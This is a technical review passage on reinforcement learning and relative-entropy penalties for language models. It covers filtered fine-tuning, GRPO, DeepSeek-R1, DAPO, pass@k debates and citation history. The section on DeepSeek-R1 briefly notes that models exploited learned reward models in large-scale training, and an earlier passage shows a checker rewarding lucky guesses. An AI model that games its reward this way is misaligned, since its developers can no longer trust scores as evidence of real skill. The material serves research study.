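If a program can check answers, there is no need for comparisons. One can sample answers, keep the correct ones and train the model to imitate them. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) applied this filtered fine-tuning to mathematics and programming in a method called ReST-EM:

1. Sample several answers to each problem from the current model.
2. Discard every answer that fails the check.
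3. Fine-tune on the remaining answers, then repeat with the new model.

The name refers to expectation-maximisation (EM), and the method is the update that Dayan and Hinton analysed in 1997, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest. With this reward, the E-step's target is the old policy restricted to correct answers, and discarding incorrect answers is rejection sampling from that target. The M-step is supervised fine-tuning on the remaining answers. The new element is the language model, which needs many gradient steps in the M-step and never completes the fit, whereas Hinton's network allowed an exact M-step.

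Even if the M-step is incomplete, Dayan and Hinton's inequality implies that the success rate cannot fall as long as the new model gives the kept answers a higher average log-probability than the old one did. This guarantee assumes exact averages over the training problems. With finite samples, the model can memorise particular solutions, and *Beyond Human Data* warns that the method needs some care to avoid overfitting. The paper also reports significant gains in mathematics and code without losses on other tasks.

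A model that could represent any distribution would reach a success rate of 1 after one round. Later rounds help because a real model fits the target only partly, and because an improved model solves problems the earlier one never solved. If the old model solves one problem 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, 32 samples of each yield about 29 and 3 correct answers. Imitating them all gives the easy problem nine times the influence of the hard one. This weighting is right for raising the average success rate, but developers who want progress on hard problems have to cap or reweight the easy ones.

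Reward-weighted regression for robots, like filtered fine-tuning, fits a policy to sampled outputs, but it weights each output by its reward instead of simply keeping or discarding it. If the answers are sampled from the reference policy and weighted by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the temperature, the regression fits the model to the Gibbs policy by minimizing the forward KL divergence. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, filtered fine-tuning is the limit of this method as β approaches zero. The Gibbs policy's normalizing constant, Z, affects only how much each problem counts in the loss.

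A small β also leaves fewer useful samples. Fan measures this by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w. When the samples come from the reference, the effective share of the samples is 1/C(π*), the inverse of the Gibbs policy's coverage coefficient. In the three-answer example, this share is 58 percent at β = 1 and 17 percent at β = 0.5. For filtered fine-tuning, it is the success rate. Korbak found that subtracting a baseline from the weights, a technique from reinforcement learning, can reduce gradient noise in such distribution-matching methods.

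### Choosing which answers and tokens to imitate

A correct answer may contain only a few steps that the model needed to learn. In *GIST*, Huang and colleagues (a different group from Huang and Zhan's) use the Gibbs policy to identify these steps. When β is small and the reference solves a problem with probability P, the Gibbs policy makes each correct answer about 1/P times as likely. This factor is the product of the factors by which the probability of each token changes. A token with reference probability q can become at most 1/q times as likely, so a token that already has a probability of 0.98 can become only about 2 percent more likely. The large gains must come from tokens with low reference probability.

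For each problem, the method samples 16 answers at temperature 1 and keeps four correct ones, and samples 16 at temperature 0.3 and keeps four wrong ones. In each correct answer, it trains only on tokens whose probability is below that answer's average, and in each wrong answer, only on tokens whose probability is above it.

The main tests weight each answer by exp(r/β), following BOLT, a 2026 method by Shu and colleagues. On school mathematics problems, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got the following results, where strict scoring requires a prescribed answer format:

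| Training data | Strict accuracy | Flexible accuracy | Tokens in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 40.9% | 46.1% | – |
| All 32 answers | 43.8% | 46.7% | 13.6 million |
| Four correct and four wrong, chosen at random | 43.1% | 48.6% | 6.6 million |
| *GIST* selection | 45.8% | 49.7% | 4.5 million |

Keeping all the correct answers, as in filtered fine-tuning, gave 44.1 and 48.1 percent. Each figure comes from one training run. Paired tests on the 1,319 questions support the gain over random selection for strict accuracy (p = 0.014) but not for flexible accuracy (p = 0.29). Compared with training on all 32 answers, the tests support the gain in flexible accuracy (p = 0.005), but the gain in strict accuracy is uncertain (p = 0.07). The reduction in tokens is clearer than the gain in accuracy, but computation falls by less because the model must still process the tokens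 left out of the loss.

The evidence is better for the rule about correct answers than for the rule about wrong ones. Replacing the unlikely tokens in correct answers with an equal number of the most likely tokens lowered the scores by 1.7 and 2.5 points. Wrong answers hardly affect the main tests, because at β = 0.1 each has only 1/22,000 of the weight of a correct answer to the same problem. The analysis also implies that the model should make wrong answers less likely, but this loss can only train it to imitate them. A version with equal weights imitated the chosen tokens of wrong answers at full strength and in every test still beat ordinary fine-tuning on all 32 answers, so correcting errors cannot explain those gains.

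### Matched tests on Qwen3

Fan compared a reward-weighted method with two standard ones, giving each the same budget for generating answers and for training. The student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the teacher was a 14-billion-parameter model. The original student solved 83 of 256 mathematics problems, and a version with an initial round of training solved 91. Starting from that version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method, reached 97, and supervised training on answers alone reached 100. Reward-weighted training on the student's fresh samples reached 106.

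These differences are too small to rank the methods. Fan's 95 percent interval for the gap between reward-weighted training and the best standard method runs from −5.5 to +6.25 percentage points, and each result comes from one seed. The interval also warrants some caution because it is centred near 0.4 points, while the observed gap is 2.3. The test supports Fan's more modest claim that weighted imitation can perform about as well as reinforcement learning at this scale.

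A second experiment shows how much these methods depend on finding correct answers. With a limit of 1,024 tokens and the model's "thinking" mode on, all the answers to a problem received the same reward in 99.2 percent of groups, so there was nothing to reinforce. Turning off that mode and allowing 2,048 tokens reduced the share to 60 percent. Fan attributes the failure to poor overlap between the samples and the Gibbs target. A more immediate cause was probably that the token limit cut answers off, since the program could extract a final answer from only 0.6 percent of them before the change and 85 percent afterwards.

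### When forward and reverse KL give different models

By the shortfall identity, maximising the penalised reward minimises the reverse divergence, KL(π || π*). Rafailov and colleagues give the reverse form, as do Huang and colleagues in *GIST*. Fan describes PPO-style training as another forward-KL fit to the Gibbs policy, which conflicts with the identity. DPO minimises neither divergence directly, because it fits differences between log-ratios on the recorded pairs.

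The direction of the KL divergence makes no difference if the model can match the target and training finds the optimum. It also matters little at the very start of training when rewards are 0 or 1. For a single problem, the exact gradients of the two objectives at the reference policy then point the same way, because exp(r/β) is a linear function of r when r takes only two values. Across several problems, the gradients can point in different directions, because forward fitting gives more weight to problems whose correct answers are rare.

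Fan nevertheless found little similarity between the update directions of weighted imitation and GRPO. Even with samples anchored to the reference, the cosine between their updates was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 means the same direction. Under the same conditions, the cosine between PPO and GRPO updates was almost exactly 1. Fan attributes the difference to the finer, token-level signal in weighted imitation, but sampling noise and different weights across problems may also contribute.

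The two directions can produce very different models when no available policy matches the target. Suppose a question has two correct answers, "5 miles" and "8 kilometres", and a model samples the number and the unit independently. The reference gives all four combinations equal probability, and correct answers earn a reward of 1. Forward fitting gives each number and each unit a probability of one half, so the model covers both correct answers but is right only half the time. Reverse fitting at β = 0.2 gives one number and its matching unit a probability of about 0.993 each, so the model is right 98.6 percent of the time but almost never gives the other correct answer.

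A language model avoids this conflict because it generates the unit after the number and conditions on it. It can face a similar conflict when the same weights have to serve many prompts, and it then also learns from different mistakes under forward and reverse fitting. Forward fitting can reuse a fixed pool of answers, but if an error is missing from the pool, training lowers its probability only indirectly, by raising the probability of other answers. Reverse fitting requires fresh samples from the current model, which include the errors it currently tends to make.

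## Training reasoning models with and without the penalty, 2024–2026

Developers have trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer, using automatic checks of mathematics and programming answers. Since 2024, some have kept the relative-entropy penalty with a small weight, some have updated its reference policy during training, and others have dropped the penalty.

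### The Gibbs policy for a right-or-wrong reward

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, and the reference model solves a problem on a share P of its attempts. The Gibbs policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by exp(1/β) and that of every wrong answer by 1, then divides both by Z. Since Z cancels in the ratio,

new odds of a correct answer = exp(1/β) × P / (1 − P)

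A success rate of 20 percent corresponds to odds of 0.25. At β = 0.5 the odds are multiplied by 7.389, which raises them to 1.847 and the success rate to about 65 percent. At β = 0.1 the success rate is 99.98 percent.

As β approaches zero, the target approaches the reference model conditioned on being correct. Its relative entropy to the reference is then −log P, where P is the probability that the reference answers correctly. For a problem that the reference solves once in a thousand attempts, this is 6.9. With β = 0.001, a model that reaches this target gains 0.999 in reward and incurs a penalty of 0.007, so the penalty hardly restrains it.

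For any β, the exact target policy succeeds at least as often as the reference on every problem, and it keeps the reference's relative probabilities among correct answers. Real training guarantees neither, because all problems share one set of weights and the model learns from a limited number of samples.

"Correct" here means only that an answer passes the check. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 10 percent of its attempts at a four-option question and guesses on the rest. It passes 32.5 percent of the time, and 69 percent of those passes are lucky guesses. Conditioning the model on passing would therefore give it a perfect score, but it would still be guessing on 69 percent of its attempts.

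### Group relative policy optimisation

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) usually trains a second large network to estimate the expected reward. Researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek removed this network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the advantage of each answer is

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

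Every token in the answer gets this advantage, and the policy update uses PPO's clipped objective. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the balance between reward and penalty. In a large group with success rate p, the reward gap between a correct and a wrong answer becomes 1/√(p(1−p)) instead of 1. The gap is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.99. GRPO with a given β therefore pushes the success rate higher than the odds formula predicts for the original reward.

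In the 2024 *DeepSeekMath* experiments, the reward came from a learned reward model, each group had 64 answers, and the penalty weight was 0.04. Training raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on school mathematics problems and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on harder competition problems. The researchers made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect and the penalty was the main explicit limit on how far the model moved. The paper also describes an iterative version that retrains the reward model and makes the current policy the new reference at the start of each round.

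### Estimating the penalty and its gradient

Ziegler and Ouyang had subtracted the penalty from the reward. GRPO instead adds an estimate of the relative entropy to the training loss, which keeps the advantage simple to compute. John Schulman compared three common estimates in a 2020 blog post. Each uses an answer sampled from the current policy π and the ratio w = π0/π, which is the answer's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one. The table applies them to the Gibbs policy at β = 1 in the three-answer example, where the true relative entropy is 0.252.

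| Estimate | Average in the example | Average gradient when a program differentiates it |
|---|---|---|
| −log w | 0.252 | Zero |
| ½ (log w)² | 0.320 | That of the intended penalty |
| w − 1 − log w | 0.252 | That of the penalty with the two policies swapped |

The first estimate is correct on average but can be negative for a single answer. The third, which GRPO uses, is also correct on average and never negative. However, Tang and Munos (2025) showed in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that differentiating such estimates usually gives the wrong gradient for the relative entropy. They also pointed to several open-source releases that do this.

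The error arises because changing the policy also changes which answers it samples, and automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed. The correct gradient is the average of −log w × ∇log π. Differentiating the first estimate gives ∇log π, which averages to zero because the probabilities always add up to one, so the term adds noise without keeping the policy close to π0. The second gives exactly −log w × ∇log π, although the estimate itself is biased. The third gives (1 − w) ∇log π, which on average is the gradient of KL(π0 || π).

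With a fixed reward and fresh samples, a program that differentiates the third estimate therefore moves toward the non-exponential optimum of the forward penalty. For a problem with a 20 percent success rate, both this optimum and the Gibbs policy succeed about 65 percent of the time at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, the forward-penalty optimum succeeds 92.2 percent of the time and the Gibbs policy 99.98 percent. Both optima preserve the relative probabilities of the correct answers.

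Language models add a second problem because each token affects which tokens come later, and therefore their penalties. Tang and Munos point out that losses computed token by token can miss this effect and give only part of the gradient. Subtracting the penalty from the reward avoids both problems if the algorithm credits each token with the penalties that follow it.

For its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, DeepSeek multiplied the third estimate by the ratio between the current policy and the policy that generated the answer. For fresh samples, differentiating this ratio adds (w − 1 − log w) ∇log π to the gradient. Adding this to (1 − w) ∇log π gives the correct result, −log w × ∇log π.

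### DeepSeek-R1 and a reference that moves

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a much longer run of GRPO. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, with no example solutions. Rules assigned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training.

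Training lasted 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. The penalty weight was 0.001, and every 400 steps the latest policy became the new reference. The penalty therefore limited how far the policy moved within each 400 steps, but not over the whole run. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, accuracy on single attempts rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 percent.

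DeepSeek gives two reasons for these choices. Over thousands of steps, a reasoning model may need to move far from its starting point, and updating the reference allows this while keeping training stable. DeepSeek also suggests that subtracting a penalty at every token, as PPO usually does, may discourage long answers. If each token adds 0.001 nats of relative entropy, an answer of 10,000 tokens adds 10 nats. At β = 0.1, the resulting penalty is 1, equal to the reward for a correct answer. The exact penalised objective also penalises the total relative entropy of an answer, so the problem is not specific to PPO.

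R1-Zero's answers were often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Under the exact Gibbs policy for a correctness reward, mixing could become more common only if the reference model already mixed languages more often in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on thousands of readable examples and then added a reward for the share of words in the target language, rather than strengthening the penalty. The language reward slightly lowered performance.

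The clipping range in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning was unusually wide. With ε = 10, a token's probability could rise to 11 times its old value before the clip applied, and the lower limit had no effect. DeepSeek reports that a tighter range cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a wider one risked instability.

### Kimi k1.5 and a squared loss

The Chinese company Moonshot AI moved the reference more often when it trained Kimi k1.5, also released in January 2025. In each iteration i, it started from the problem

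maximise E[r] − β KL(π || π_i)

where π_i is the policy at the start of that iteration. This is mirror descent with relative entropy, the method of which relative entropy policy search is also an instance, as Neu and colleagues explain. The solution is the Gibbs policy with π_i as its reference, and taking logarithms gives

r − β log Z = β log( π*/π_i )

Moonshot turned this equation into a loss, the average over sampled answers of

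( r − β log Z − β log( π/π_i ) )²

With exact averages and a flexible enough model, the loss is zero at the Gibbs policy. Since Z is unknown, Moonshot replaced β log Z with the mean reward of the sampled answers. The replacement is accurate only when β is large compared with the spread of rewards. For a problem with a 20 percent success rate, the mean reward is 0.2, while β log Z is 0.217 at β = 5 and 0.839 at β = 0.1.

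The resulting gradient has two parts. One raises the probability of answers that score above the mean, much as GRPO does, but without dividing by the standard deviation. The other is β times the gradient of ½ (log(π/π_i))², the second estimate in the table above.

### Dropping the penalty

In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and several universities removed the penalty in *DAPO*, since a reasoning model can move far from its starting point anyway. Their model, trained from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, scored 50 percent on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had earlier reached 47 percent with the same base model and twice as many training steps.

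This does not show that removing the penalty helped. A standard GRPO run reached 30 percent, and the researchers then added five techniques one at a time:

| Added technique | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ignoring answers cut off by the length limit | 36% |
| A higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| A gradual penalty for excessive length | 41% |
| Equal weight for every token | 42% |
| Replacing questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50% |

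None of these steps isolates the effect of the penalty. The competition has only 30 problems, so the three-point lead over DeepSeek amounts to about one problem, even though the researchers averaged over 32 attempts. Their argument is strongest against a heavy penalty with a fixed reference, and it does not rule out a light penalty whose reference is updated during training, as in R1.

*DAPO* still limits updates by clipping the probability ratio, but raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 to give unlikely tokens more room to grow. Under the old limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the clip applies, while one with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. *DAPO* reports that the higher limit kept the policy's entropy from collapsing. It also uses rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. In the exact Gibbs policy this would square the factor by which the odds grow,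 but GRPO's normalisation cancels the difference.

Several later projects also left out the penalty. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long answers, follows *DAPO* in omitting it. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) and *AgentMath* (2025) omit it to encourage exploration. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with tools, also leaves it out. The French developer Mistral AI removed it when training its Magistral models in 2025, because the policy moved far from the reference anyway and running a copy of the reference model took too much computation.

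Open-weight developers, who publish their models' parameters, differ in how they use the penalty. Moonshot kept its moving reference for Kimi K2. DeepSeek reported with V3.2 that the best penalty weight depends on the subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. Closed laboratories disclose little about such choices. *DAPO* states that developers of leading reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, conceal key training details in their public accounts.

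### Whether training reaches beyond the reference model

Reinforcement learning makes reasoning models more accurate on a single attempt, but it is less clear whether it lets them solve problems that the original model could not have solved with many attempts. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For one problem with success rate p per sample, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

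In 2025, Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after training with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better when allowed one or a few attempts at each problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly made the model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

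A small example shows how the two curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves one problem 50 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time, and training changes these rates to 95 and 0.1 percent. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 26 to 48 percent, but average pass@128 falls from 96 to 56 percent.

The exact Gibbs policy never lowers the success rate on any problem, so it could not produce this fall in pass@k. At β = 0.5, it would raise the second rate from 2 to 13 percent. The fall must therefore come from the training process, through shared weights, sampling noise or the tendency of ordinary gradients to favour answers that are already common. The earlier results on mode collapse show that adding a penalty does not by itself prevent such a fall.

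*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes penalising the trained policy for losing answers that the base model gives. The penalty is either forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two policies with their average. The method estimates the forward part on answers sampled from the base model. GRPO's third estimate also has the gradient of a forward penalty, but only on text sampled from the current policy, so it cannot restore a line of reasoning if the policy no longer generates the start of it.

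Other researchers dispute the conclusion that training cannot expand the set of problems a model can solve. In 2025, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer in their ProRL project, using a relative-entropy penalty and a periodically reset reference. They found tasks that the trained model could solve and the base model could not, however many attempts it had. Wen and colleagues argued that pass@k overrates base models, because with enough attempts a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. This objection matters most for questions with few possible answers, such as multiple choice. When Wen and colleagues also required sound reasoning, the trained models kept their advantage.

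Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, regard most reported extensions as modest or dependent on special training designs. They also cite a lower bound that Foster and colleagues proved in 2025. In the worst case, the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal penalised policy is at least of the order of

min( C, exp(R/β) )

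where R is the maximum reward and C is the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the probability of any answer. For a right-or-wrong reward and a small β, C is about 1/P. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, training may therefore need about a million samples, no fewer than simply sampling until an answer is correct. However, this is a worst case. A model that first learns from easier problems may become much more likely to solve a hard one.

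Yuan and Xie's experiments show that the form of the input can make a large difference. They trained language models with GRPO to solve three kinds of puzzle one move at a time: Sudoku; Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes to targets; and Futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs. One version of each model saw the starting board and the moves so far. The other saw only the current board, a Markov state, which contains everything needed to choose the next move. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, in percent:

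| Puzzle | Model's input | Average success, before → after | Pass@128, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Past moves | 16.1 → 93.5 | 98 → 97 |
| Sudoku | Current board | 34.2 → 97.1 | 100 → 98 |
| Sokoban | Past moves | 0.2 → 2.3 | 22 → 4 |
| Sokoban | Current board | 0.4 → 76.1 | 28 → 81 |
| Futoshiki | Past moves | 0.0 → 0.1 | 5 → 7 |
| Futoshiki | Current board | 0.1 → 75.0 | 11 → 85 |

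In Sokoban and Futoshiki, the models that saw the current board learned to solve many puzzles that they had failed in all 128 attempts before reinforcement learning. The formula for one prompt cannot explain this, because the models applied what they had learned on some puzzles to others. But pass@128 fell slightly in Sudoku, where it had almost no room to rise, so it is too strong to say that such models consistently exceed their earlier limits.

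The experiment also differs from ordinary reasoning training because Yuan and Xie did not let the models write out their reasoning, which would have allowed them to work out future boards themselves. A separately trained model supplied the current board during testing. The results therefore show the value of an explicit state when a model cannot keep track of one in written reasoning, but not how much it would help a model that can.

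### Sharpening the base model without training

If training mainly concentrates a model on solutions it already has, a better sampling method might achieve the same gain. Karan and Du tested this in 2025 with power sampling, which raises the base model's probability for each complete answer to a power α and rescales:

π(y) = π0(y)^α / Z

This is a Gibbs policy with reward log π0(y) and penalty weight β = 1/(α − 1), so β is 1/3 when α = 4. The method needs no correctness check, since it rewards an answer only for being likely under the base model.

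Power sampling differs from the usual practice of lowering the temperature at each token. Suppose a model starts with token a 40 percent of the time and token b 60 percent. Token a always leads to the same answer, while b leads to six equally likely ones. Raising the token probabilities to the fourth power makes the model start with b 84 percent of the time. But each answer that starts with b has only a 10 percent probability, so power sampling, which raises the probabilities of complete answers to the fourth power, starts with a 98 percent of the time.

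Karan and Du approximate this distribution by repeatedly regenerating part of an answer and randomly keeping or rejecting each new version based on the ratio of probabilities. On single attempts at mathematics, programming and science questions, their method performed nearly as well as models trained with GRPO, and sometimes better. It also avoided the loss of variety over repeated attempts, but generated many more tokens for each answer.

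These results support the view that base models can already produce many of the solutions that training makes common, but they do not show that training only sharpens the base model, since two different methods can reach similar scores. Power sampling also depends on likely answers being good. In the three-answer example, it would choose A, the worst answer, 98 percent of the time at α = 4.

### Relative entropy and forgetting

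A model trained without the penalty may not drift as far from its reference as it could. Shenfeld and colleagues found in *RL's Razor* (2025) that reinforcement learning on a new task damaged a model's earlier abilities less than supervised fine-tuning that reached similar performance. Across both methods, the relative entropy between the base and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot.

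The correctness formula suggests why. Many policies can solve a problem every time, and the one with the smallest relative entropy KL(π || π0) is the reference policy conditioned on a correct answer. Suppose the reference gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05. Conditioning raises these to 0.75 and 0.25, and the resulting policy has a relative entropy of 1.61. If the examples for supervised fine-tuning contain only the second answer, a policy that imitates them perfectly has a relative entropy of 3.00 and gets the same reward.

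Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, so it tends to strengthen solutions that were already likely. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that this favours solutions close to the original model even without an explicit penalty, and prove a version of the claim under idealised conditions. They also trained a model by supervised learning on examples constructed to minimise the relative entropy, and it forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. The training target therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm. The finding is empirical and comes from a limited set of models and tasks, and a long run without a penalty could still move the model far enough to cause substantial forgetting.

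### Preparing the reference for reinforcement learning

Developers often fine-tune a model on example solutions before reinforcement learning begins. In *GIFT*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary supervised fine-tuning leaves too little variety in the model's outputs for reinforcement learning. It trains the model to give the example's token a probability of 1 at every step. If training reached that target and the fine-tuned model became the reference for a penalty, giving any other token a positive probability would make the penalty infinite.

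An alternative to ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses a Gibbs target for each token. It multiplies the base model's probability for the example's token by exp(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one, which leaves the other tokens' relative probabilities unchanged. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning is the limit as β goes to zero. The factors from two training stages multiply, so in theory supervised fine-tuning can do part of the total reweighting and leave the rest to reinforcement learning. This division is exact only if both stages use the same reward, but here supervised fine-tuning rewards matching an example token, while reinforcement learning rewards a correct final answer.

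Zhao and colleagues compared *GIFT* with ordinary fine-tuning, following each with the same GRPO stage. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on six mathematics and programming tests was 55.1 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 59.6 percent after *GIFT*. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 34.1 and 39.1 percent. *GIFT* also led on four tests outside the training subjects, by 4.3 and 8.3 points respectively. Label smoothing and distillation, two common ways of softening the targets, fell far short of these gains.

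The results before reinforcement learning give some support to the idea that *GIFT* preserves variety. On four mathematics tests, the Qwen model had a slightly lower pass@1 after *GIFT* than after ordinary fine-tuning (46.1 against 46.6 percent) but a higher pass@8 (63.2 against 58.0 percent). The Llama model's pass@8 was almost the same after either method.

The settings make the explanation less certain. The Qwen experiments used β = 0.05, so the factor is exp(20), or about 485 million. The target then gives the example's token a probability above 99 percent unless the base model gave it less than about one in five million. For most tokens, the target is almost the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. The Llama experiments used β = 0.1, which raises that base-model threshold to about 0.45 percent and leaves more room for alternatives. The Qwen gains may therefore depend mainly on how the method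 handles the few tokens to which the base model gives extremely low probability.

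## Who built on whom

Almost every method described so far uses the same formula, but this is weak evidence of borrowing, because anyone who adds a relative-entropy penalty to expected reward can derive the Gibbs policy in a few lines. Reference lists are better evidence, and explicit acknowledgements are better still. They show that work on fine-tuning language models drew on work in music generation, which in turn drew on control theory. They give less support to the idea that this fine-tuning also drew on relative entropy policy search (REPS), although several papers from 2026 cite REPS as a source.

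### What the papers credit

The table shows whom eight papers credit when they introduce their objective or its solution. A dash means the paper names nobody from that strand at that point, though it may do so elsewhere.

| Paper | Expectation-maximisation and planning as inference | KL control | Maximum entropy | REPS or reward-weighted regression | Other main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
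| Peters and colleagues (REPS, 2010) | – | – | – | – | Kakade; Bagnell and Schneider |
| Jaques and colleagues (2016) | – | Todorov; Kappen; Rawlik | Ziebart | REPS | Schulman (TRPO) |
| Levine's tutorial (2018) | Toussaint | Todorov; Kappen | Ziebart | – | – |
| Ziegler and colleagues (2019) | – | – | – | – | Jaques |
| Korbak and colleagues (2022) | – | – | – | – | Levine; Jaques; Ziegler |
| Yuan and Xie (2026) | – | – | Ziebart | – | Neu; Ouyang |
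| Fan (2026) | – | – | – | REPS | Abdolmaleki (MPO); Levine; Ouyang; Rafailov |
| Huang and colleagues (*GIST*, 2026) | – | – | Ziebart | REPS | Korbak; Rafailov; Ouyang |

The first column is nearly empty. Dayan and Hinton's 1997 proof covers filtered fine-tuning as a special case, but Peters, Jaques, Ziegler, Korbak, Fan and Huang don't cite it. The control theorists also drop out of later reference lists. Ziegler credits Jaques for the penalty, and Korbak credits Jaques and Ziegler, so a reader starting from Korbak's paper would have to follow citations back two or three steps to find Todorov.

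### What REPS drew on

Peters and colleagues start from Kakade's natural gradient and call Bagnell and Schneider's interpretation of it in terms of relative entropy a "key insight to this paper". They also note that linear programming can solve their problem if the relative-entropy bound is removed, and cite Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes for this.

The REPS paper's reference list does not include Todorov, Kappen, Toussaint, Ziebart, or Dayan and Hinton. The paper is six pages long and has only 16 references, so an omission may just reflect a lack of space. Peters probably knew about the work on expectation-maximisation (EM), because he had helped to develop reward-weighted regression from Dayan and Hinton's approach, and the REPS paper mentions reward-weighted regression by name. Peters and colleagues also cite Furmston and Barber's *Variational methods for reinforcement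 learning* (2010) as the source of two test problems they adapted, but they do not discuss its approach.

The REPS paper contains no comparable sign of familiarity with Todorov's or Kappen's work. It is plausible that Peters and colleagues discovered the exponential weighting independently, because the natural-gradient literature had already given them the relative entropy, and a Lagrange multiplier turns a bound on relative entropy into an exponential weight. They also used relative entropy to keep a learner close to its data, which was not Todorov's purpose.

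Researchers rarely settle such questions in print, as Rawlik and colleagues did when they called dynamic policy programming an independent discovery.

### From control theory to language models

Each step from KL control to language models is well documented. Jaques and colleagues describe their method as KL control, cite Todorov, Kappen and Rawlik for it, and say that Ψ-learning and G-learning inspired them. They also keep Rawlik's symbol Ψ. These explicit links are much stronger evidence that they built on the earlier work than a shared exponential form would be.

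Jaques and colleagues also explain how their purpose differed from their sources'. Fox, Pakman and Tishby introduced G-learning in 2015 to stop a learner from overestimating the value of its actions, and penalised departures from a uniform policy. Rawlik used a reference policy that changed during learning, but Jaques and colleagues needed a fixed one to preserve what their network had already learned. Earlier translation and dialogue projects had also trained a network on examples and then improved it with rewards, but without a penalty to stop the second stage from overwriting the first.

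Ziegler and colleagues write that they are "following" both of Jaques's papers in using a KL constraint, but they trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead of a form of Q-learning. They took the practice of asking people to compare outputs from a 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, which had applied it in simulated environments. Fine-tuning from human feedback therefore draws on several lines of work, including KL control, which contributed the penalty with a fixed reference.

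InstructGPT built on Ziegler's paper. Korbak and colleagues cite Ziegler's paper for the basic recipe and list the 2020 summarisation paper and InstructGPT among those that used it. Jeff Wu and Paul Christiano co-wrote Ziegler's paper and both of these later ones.

The penalty spread more widely than the theory behind it. In 2022, sixteen years after Todorov introduced his linearly solvable problems, Korbak and colleagues wrote that the motivation for the penalty was "not widely understood". They derived the penalty again with the help of Levine's tutorial. They cite Jaques's 2019 dialogue paper for the name "KL-control", although Kappen and others had used the term earlier.

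Text-generation researchers had separately begun to use the exponential of the reward. In 2016, Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues trained translation models on altered versions of the correct answer, with weights that fell exponentially as the number of edits rose. Jaques and colleagues discuss this method, called reward augmented maximum likelihood, but reject it for their own problem because it requires a supply of good outputs close to a known answer, and they were still trying to find good outputs.

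### From reward-weighted regression to DPO

The second proposed route runs from reward-weighted regression to direct preference optimisation (DPO). The better-documented descendants of reward-weighted regression are methods that imitate sampled answers in proportion to a weight. Huang and colleagues describe their BOLT training method as in the spirit of reward-weighted regression, and cite both Peters and Schaal's original paper and the later advantage-weighted regression. Fan also cites advantage-weighted regression and trains with a reward-weighted imitation loss. Both methods use losses similar to that of reward-weighted regression.

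DPO's loss depends on a model of how people choose between two answers, which reward-weighted regression does not have. Reward-weighted regression could have contributed at most the starting point, the formula for the Gibbs policy. Korbak and colleagues had published that formula for language models the year before DPO, so Rafailov and colleagues had at least one closer source. A citation of reward-weighted regression would therefore show where they found a known result, but would not make DPO a version of the older method.

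### Why papers from 2026 cite REPS

Fan calls the Gibbs form "classical" in REPS and in work on reinforcement learning as inference. Huang and colleagues cite REPS, Korbak and DPO together for the same formula, and *EMA Policy Gradient* also cites REPS as a source. These citations could mean that the idea came from REPS, or that later researchers recognised their formula in an older paper.

Most of these connections are better explained as recognition of earlier results than as building on them. Korbak and colleagues do not cite REPS, so the three sources that Huang and colleagues list do not form a chain of citations. Fan derives the formula from scratch. Fan and Huang also address a different problem, because they penalise departures from a fixed language model rather than from recent data.

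Other papers trace the same objective to different sources. Yuan and Xie credit Ziebart's work on maximum entropy, Neu and colleagues, and InstructGPT. These sources connect to REPS only indirectly, through Neu and colleagues, who showed that REPS is a form of mirror descent. Since papers from the same year often disagree about where the objective came from, researchers probably don't remember it as having a single origin.

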